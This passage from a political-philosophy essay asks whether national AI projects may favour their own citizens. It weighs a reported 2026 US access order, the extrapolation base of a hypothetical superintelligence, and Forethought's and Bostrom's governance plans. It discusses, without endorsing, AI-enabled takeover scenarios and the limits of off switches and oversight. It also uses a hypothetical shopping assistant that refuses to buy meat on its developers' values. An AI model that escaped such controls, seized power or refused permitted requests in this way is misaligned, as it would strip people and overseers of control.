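A national AI project has to meet the same test: it *inherits* the historical settlement if the reasons for accepting old borders are also reasons for accepting the project. Its defenders *misuse* the settlement if they appeal to the border where those reasons no longer apply. Some of the reasons concern insiders, who need a government to protect them and a lasting electorate. Others concern outsiders, who can usually accept having no vote in other countries if six conditions hold reasonably well.

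The answer changes as the stakes rise. At the low end, a government builds a language model for its own public services, perhaps with a constitution like the one Beltoft and colleagues proposed for Denmark. In a more serious case, one government controls one of the most capable systems in the world, or can at least decide who may use it. In the most serious case, a government builds a superintelligent system, far better than any person at nearly every kind of thinking, and includes only its own citizens in the extrapolation base. Such a system is hypothetical and may never exist.

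| Condition | Public-service model | Leading system under one state's control | Hypothetical superintelligence serving one nation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions mostly bind the people inside | Mostly holds, except for decisions such as visas | Often fails, because people abroad depend on the system | Fails |
| Nearly everyone has a state of their own | Holds as well as it does now | Holds, but many states could do little to help | Holds only in name |
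| No state can dominate all the others | Holds | Depends on how far ahead the system is | Fails unless rivals keep up |
| Decisions can later be changed | Holds | Has mostly held so far | Fails unless the builders allow for it |
| People can leave | Holds for most outsiders | Partly holds, because they can use a weaker system | Fails, because there is nowhere to go |
| Law limits what a state may do to foreigners | Holds | Weak | Fails if nobody can enforce it |

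### A model that people can do without

Suppose a shopping assistant refuses to buy meat because its developers think eating meat is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether the developers have coerced a customer who wants some. They think it depends on whether she can easily get meat elsewhere. If she can use a different assistant or walk to the butcher, the refusal restricts her no more than a vegan supermarket does. But if everyone has to shop through that one assistant, the developers are deciding whether she can eat meat.

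By this standard, a Danish public-service model does nothing to the Portuguese teacher, who never has to use it. The Polish nurse in Aarhus has a stronger complaint. If she can only file her taxes through the model, she can't escape its mistakes by choosing a competitor, and she has no vote in Danish general elections. The engineer in Bangalore can't take her Danish visa application to anyone else either. Denmark owes both of them a reason for the decision and somebody to appeal to, just as it would if a human official had made it.

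With those safeguards, the settlement also applies to the Danish model, because most of the model's effects stay in Denmark, Danes can change it next year, and few people elsewhere have to live with it. Denmark may build Danish customs into the model for much the same reason that it may decide what Danish schools teach.

### Why a government may favour its citizens

Governments owe their own citizens most. A Danish health minister who spent her AI budget on Portuguese hospitals would be neglecting the people she is responsible for. In Goodin's analogy, a lifeguard may watch only her own stretch of beach, but only because the other swimmers have lifeguards too. Even then, her special duty to her own swimmers doesn't allow her to harm the others. Similarly, a government's duty to its citizens can justify giving them a service that foreigners don't get, but not harming foreigners to provide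 it.

Defenders of national projects can add that an elected government answers to voters. This argument is strongest when the alternative is a private company building *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), a system that can do essentially all the economically useful work that people can do, and do it more cheaply. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *AGI and World Government* (2026) that a company's AGI would probably obey the chief executive or, at best, a board that answers to the largest shareholders. Nobody designed company boards to govern a country, whereas democratic government is the best way of controlling political power that people have tried.

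The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that a government project would be more representative. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he points out that the United States has 4.2 per cent of the world's people, so an American government project would exclude the other 95.8 per cent. Even Americans might not control it. During the Second World War, only a few congressional leaders knew about the atomic bomb project, and Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of it until President Roosevelt died.

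Forethought is probably right about which project would treat Americans better. Elections let citizens punish a government that mistreats them, but they protect foreigners only if enough citizens vote on their behalf. Voters have rarely removed a government for what it did to people abroad, and they have sometimes rewarded one for it.

A government can also tell other countries to build their own AI systems. This is a good answer for a model like Switzerland's Apertus, but much less useful for the most capable systems. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) forecasts from present trends that the largest training run will cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade, roughly Switzerland's annual economic output. The answer also becomes dishonest if the leading government stops other countries from trying, for example by blocking them from buying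 the chips.

### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut foreigners off from its two most capable models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Broadband Breakfast's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline to Comply* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the order the government's most significant step yet to restrict access to the most advanced AI. According to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026), officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

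LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* quotes Anthropic's figure of hundreds of millions of people, which is the best available evidence of how far such a model reaches. The public version was three days old, so the figure may count everyone who could have used it rather than everyone who had. Even so, a government elected by one country took the model away from people all over the world before most of them had heard of the order.

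The order was tolerable for most of those people, but mainly because little was at stake. They lost a product they had only just acquired, Anthropic's older models still worked, other companies sold similar ones, and the government lifted the restrictions within three weeks. Nobody abroad had a right to a hearing, and no foreign government could have done much in 90 minutes.

Suppose instead that a hospital in Lisbon had used the model for two years to plan its operations, and had let go of the staff who used to plan them. The same order would then put patients at risk. Mondaq warns that many companies outside the United States could lose American AI tools that may be critical to them. A state has no general duty to share everything it has, but letting people come to depend on something and then removing it without notice is worse than never having offered it.

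Using a leading system against foreigners would be worse still. If a government used it to break into Portuguese banks, the fact that the victims were foreign would not excuse it. Harm can also be unintended. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI for human flourishing, warns that developers who optimise a system for rich, well-connected societies can end up taking resources from other people or building in biases against them. It does not measure how often this happens, but carbon emissions also harm people abroad without anyone intending it, for example by contributing to flooding in Vanuatu.

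A government that controls a leading system is therefore only partly justified in putting its own citizens first. It may let its own hospitals and power companies repair their software first, since somebody has to be first and it is responsible for them. But the border doesn't justify leaving the same weaknesses open in Lisbon for years if the government could easily help. Its justification also weakens as the system gets further ahead of its rivals, because outsiders then can't switch to another one. Steingrüber and Baum suggest keeping several AI systems with different values available for every important purpose, which would also protect outsiders, even without a vote.

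### A project that governs everyone

Forethought describes how the board of the first project to build AGI might become, in effect, the government of the world. The board would have final say over the system's goals. If the system could then do AI research itself, progress might speed up so much that the project soon had a superintelligence while everyone else was far behind. With that lead, the project might automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival.

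Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast AI improves, how long that continues and whether one project can do it alone. Other countries might also keep the balance of power by threatening war or by refusing to supply the machines that make chips. But Forethought thinks nobody can rule it out on present evidence, which seems fair.

In such a world, borders might be the reason the board got its power, but they could not justify that power. The Portuguese teacher accepts having no vote in Denmark because the Danes cannot give Portugal orders. Her position under the board would be more like that of Indians in 1939, whose viceroy answered only to London. She could not move out of the project's reach, and Portugal could no longer protect her from it.

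The project's own citizens might lose control of it as well. *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that whoever controlled such a system could defeat the army and ignore Congress, so elections would continue only if the controllers allowed them. One reader replied that the United States has had atomic bombs for decades, and that Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientists who built the first one, did not take over the country. This is only partly reassuring, because Oppenheimer would have needed thousands of soldiers and officials to obey him, and a superintelligence might be able to do their work. The argument that an elected government answers to its voters is therefore least reliable for a project that could build superintelligence.

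### Whose wishes should count

The programmers of this hypothetical system would have to choose its extrapolation base. Yudkowsky wanted it to include everyone alive, partly because the programmers "do not deserve, a priori, to cast a vote larger than anyone else". He thought that happening to have the job gave them no right to decide the future of humanity.

He also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the AI's starting point. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers who are unusually careful and afraid of making a mistake. They ask themselves what advice they would give an American atheist building the same machine. They can't hope to persuade him to include only Muslims, so the best they can do is ask him to include the whole world. They should then follow that advice themselves.

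The same exercise works for governments. Officials in Washington would be horrified by a Chinese superintelligence that took account only of Chinese citizens. They could not persuade Beijing to take account only of Americans, but they could ask it to include everyone. Yudkowsky added that the AI's first instructions should not mention who gets Alsace-Lorraine, the region that France and Germany fought over for generations. A base limited to French citizens would break this rule, since most people in Strasbourg are French citizens only because of how the last of those wars ended.

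A government that is sure of winning the race has no practical need to think this way. The fairness of the advice may not persuade it, but the fear of conflict might. Forethought expects that countries facing a foreign world government would be more willing to steal the system, neglect safety to catch up, or bomb the data centres.

Bostrom argued further in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if the project goes wrong, it could kill people everywhere, including many who never agreed to the risk, so fairness requires at least that everyone share in the benefits if it goes right. In a 2023 survey cited in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38 per cent of AI researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Bostrom's argument shows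 that outsiders should get something in return for the risk, but it doesn't by itself show that they should be in the base, since money might be enough.

If the base should not stop at citizens, why should it stop at living people? Arbital answers that the living can let others in later. If people ought to care about animals, their better-informed selves will, and can use their influence to protect animals. But if the builders included animals from the start and this turned out to be a mistake, it might be impossible to undo. The dead will not suffer from the result or complain about it. Infants and people in remote tribes can't complain effectively either, but they will have to live in the future that the AI shapes, so ignoring them seems much less fair than ignoring the dead. "Everyone alive" is also a simple line that people could agree on without long negotiations.

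These reasons do not all support the same base. A commenter on Arbital objects that giving everyone equal weight would take much influence away from researchers, investors and regulators. These people are best able to obstruct the project, so someone who only wanted to prevent conflict would give them more weight than others, and would give a strong country more weight than a weak one. Only fairness explains why a remote tribe should count at all, since it could not start a fight over AI. Anyone who agrees that the tribe belongs in the base is therefore relying on fairness, which gives no reason to leave out the Portuguese.

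*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that humanity has no consistent goal for an AI to serve, because people's interests conflict and helping one group often harms another. This may be a good objection to building such an AI at all, but it does not favour a national base. The people of Northern Ireland, who number fewer than two million, have never agreed about which country they should belong to. Yudkowsky's AI is supposed to act only where people's wishes agree, and to shut down safely if it finds no agreement. A smaller base might agree about more, but that agreement means little if the project gets it by leaving out the people who would have said no.

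### Would better-informed citizens protect foreigners?

A defender of the national base can reply that it doesn't need to include outsiders, because most citizens would like to be kinder than they are. Their idealised selves would surely care about foreigners, so the AI would look after foreigners too.

Arbital says much the same about animals, but adds that if the wishes of the people included are enough to protect those left out, the programmers could leave out everyone except themselves.

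To see how much the citizens would have to care about outsiders, suppose a country has 0.34 billion citizens, about as many as the United States, and 7.9 billion people live elsewhere. The AI is considering a plan that would give each citizen 1 unit of wellbeing and take 0.1 units from each outsider. In total, the citizens would gain 0.34 billion units and the outsiders would lose 0.79 billion.

Let *w* be the weight that idealised citizens give to an outsider's loss, compared with an equal loss of their own. If *w* is 0 they ignore outsiders, and if it is 1 they count everyone equally. They approve of the plan if

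0.34 − 0.79*w* > 0,

which means that *w* must be below about 0.43. Citizens who gave a foreigner 40 per cent of the weight they gave each other would care far more about foreigners than most voters seem to today, and they would still go ahead. With everyone counted equally, the plan would fail, because it destroys 0.45 billion more units than it creates.

The result depends on the numbers. If each outsider lost only 0.04 units, the plan would pass even with everyone counted equally. If each lost 0.5, it would pass only if *w* were below about 0.09. Yudkowsky's AI would also not just add up gains and losses, but the example shows that some concern for foreigners may not be enough to protect them. To stop the original plan, idealised citizens would have to give a foreigner more than two-fifths of the weight they give each other. Knowing more would not guarantee that. A mother who knew everything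 about every child in the world would probably still put her own first, and might not wish to be different.

The defender can reverse the example to show that a worldwide base could exploit a small country. A plan that made each citizen 1 unit worse off and each outsider 0.1 better off would pass if the AI simply added up everyone's gains and losses. Yudkowsky acknowledged a similar danger, that 80 per cent of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20. His provisional rule that it should take less agreement to stop something than to bring it about would help, since the people about to lose would object strongly. But the rule helps only people in the base. Under a national base, outsiders' objections would influence the AI only through citizens' sympathy for them.

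Even if citizens did count everyone equally, outsiders would still depend on the citizens' goodwill and on the programmers correctly working out what the citizens would want. If the programmers got it wrong, the outsiders could do nothing about it.

### Shares, votes and off switches

Forethought has drafted a plan that would give outsiders some of what they lack. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, which the United States and other countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States would own 52 per cent of the AGI project, and eight other founders, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would own 15 per cent between them. Other countries and companies could buy 23 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent would go to all countries "in good standing", half divided equally and half by population. To be in good standing, a country would have to refrain from training very large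 AI models without permission and from attacking the members. Countries in good standing could also trade in AI products, and the project would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty.

These benefits could be worth a great deal to a poor country, but they are unequal. By a rough calculation, India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1 per cent of the project, although it would not have to pay for it. Receiving profits also wouldn't let India stop a foreign board from doing something it opposes. A country that accepted the deal could no longer build a leading system of its own, so nobody could answer its objections to this one by telling it to build one.

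Votes are allocated by share, and major decisions, such as limits on what the AI may aim for, need two-thirds of the votes. The United States could therefore block any major decision by itself, and would need about 15 more percentage points to pass one. In Forethought's summary of the plan, two-thirds of the nine founders must also agree, but the draft treaty does not include this requirement. Without it, the United States could change the AI's aims even if all eight other founders objected, as long as enough countries that bought in later supported the change.

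The founders would have some physical protection too. Each would have access to off switches for the data centres and hold part of the encrypted model, which nobody could unlock without two-thirds of the founders. The draft treaty also says that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person. This would rule out a superintelligence that served only Americans, but perhaps not one that served only the citizens of the founding countries, who make up about 9 per cent of the world's population.

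Forethought admits that its plan for a coalition of democracies is "unjust to most of the world's population", and published it as unfinished work with many details that are probably wrong. It defends the plan mainly by arguing that the United States would never accept a world democracy. It also fears that a world electorate might favour authoritarian rule. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the coalition.

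Forethought also argues, less convincingly, that going from one ruler to a hundred million voters adds much more moral diversity than going from hundreds of millions of voters to all 8 billion people, because the first step multiplies the number of people represented by a hundred million and the second only by about ten. But representing many people already does not justify excluding the rest. Giving Swiss women the vote in 1971 only doubled the electorate, and nobody thinks that made it a minor matter.

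Bostrom proposes that one or more companies build AGI, that people and governments everywhere buy shares in them, and that the host government promise not to seize them. Other governments could also regulate what the companies sell in their territory and, as a last resort, seize data centres there. He compares this arrangement with a government project using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, if everyone has the same, to almost 1, if one person has everything. An American government project would score about 0.96 even if every American had an equal stake in it, while world share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

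Bostrom's proposal therefore looks slightly more equal, but this comparison covers only ownership of shares, not control of the company. In his illustration, founders and other key parties would receive shares that carry a thousand votes each, which could make control far more concentrated than ownership. He acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. That is a fair question about the next few years, the period he has in mind. But the proposal does not help a woman in a refugee camp who owns no shares and has no government to buy them for her.

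Outside checks may also stop working as the system becomes more capable. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that rulers and ruled think at roughly the same level. People can hold a central bank to account because other economists can follow its reasoning. Rost tests an imaginary superintelligent authority against six requirements and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, for example by limiting what the authority may decide. He doubts that any design could fix the other two, because people could neither follow the authority's reasoning nor effectively resist it. An off switch would be of little use if the government couldn't tell when to use it.

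If Rost is right, outsiders need their veto before anyone builds the superintelligence. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal of this kind. Once AI reached agreed levels of capability, the United States would stop developing the most advanced systems for a month and invite other countries to write treaties about what to do next. A month is very short, and Forethought is unsure whether anyone could enforce the results, but the Marshallese would have welcomed even a month's hearing before the Bravo test. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* goes further and argues that halting the race would take coordination among all the relevant companies and governments.

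Arbital describes a veto that could be adapted for outsiders. The AI would first work out what everyone alive would want, then work out what the project's contributors would want and use that only to accept or reject the first result as a whole. If the contributors rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out any wishes that would lead people to disregard everyone else if they had the power. If they rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This protects the contributors from a cruel majority without letting them choose the outcome. A national project could give the same yes-or-no vote to the rest of the world. This would stop the plan in the invented example, but a national base would still be unfair because outsiders could only reject what citizens wanted and could not ask for anything themselves.

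A veto before the system exists would have to belong to governments, many of which do not represent their people. A dictator who refused to let a foreign AI govern his country might be protecting his subjects from a permanent loss of control, or only protecting his own position. A single government could also hold out for money. Requiring agreement from, say, two-thirds of the countries outside the project would make that harder and would still let the project go ahead with anything that most of them could accept.
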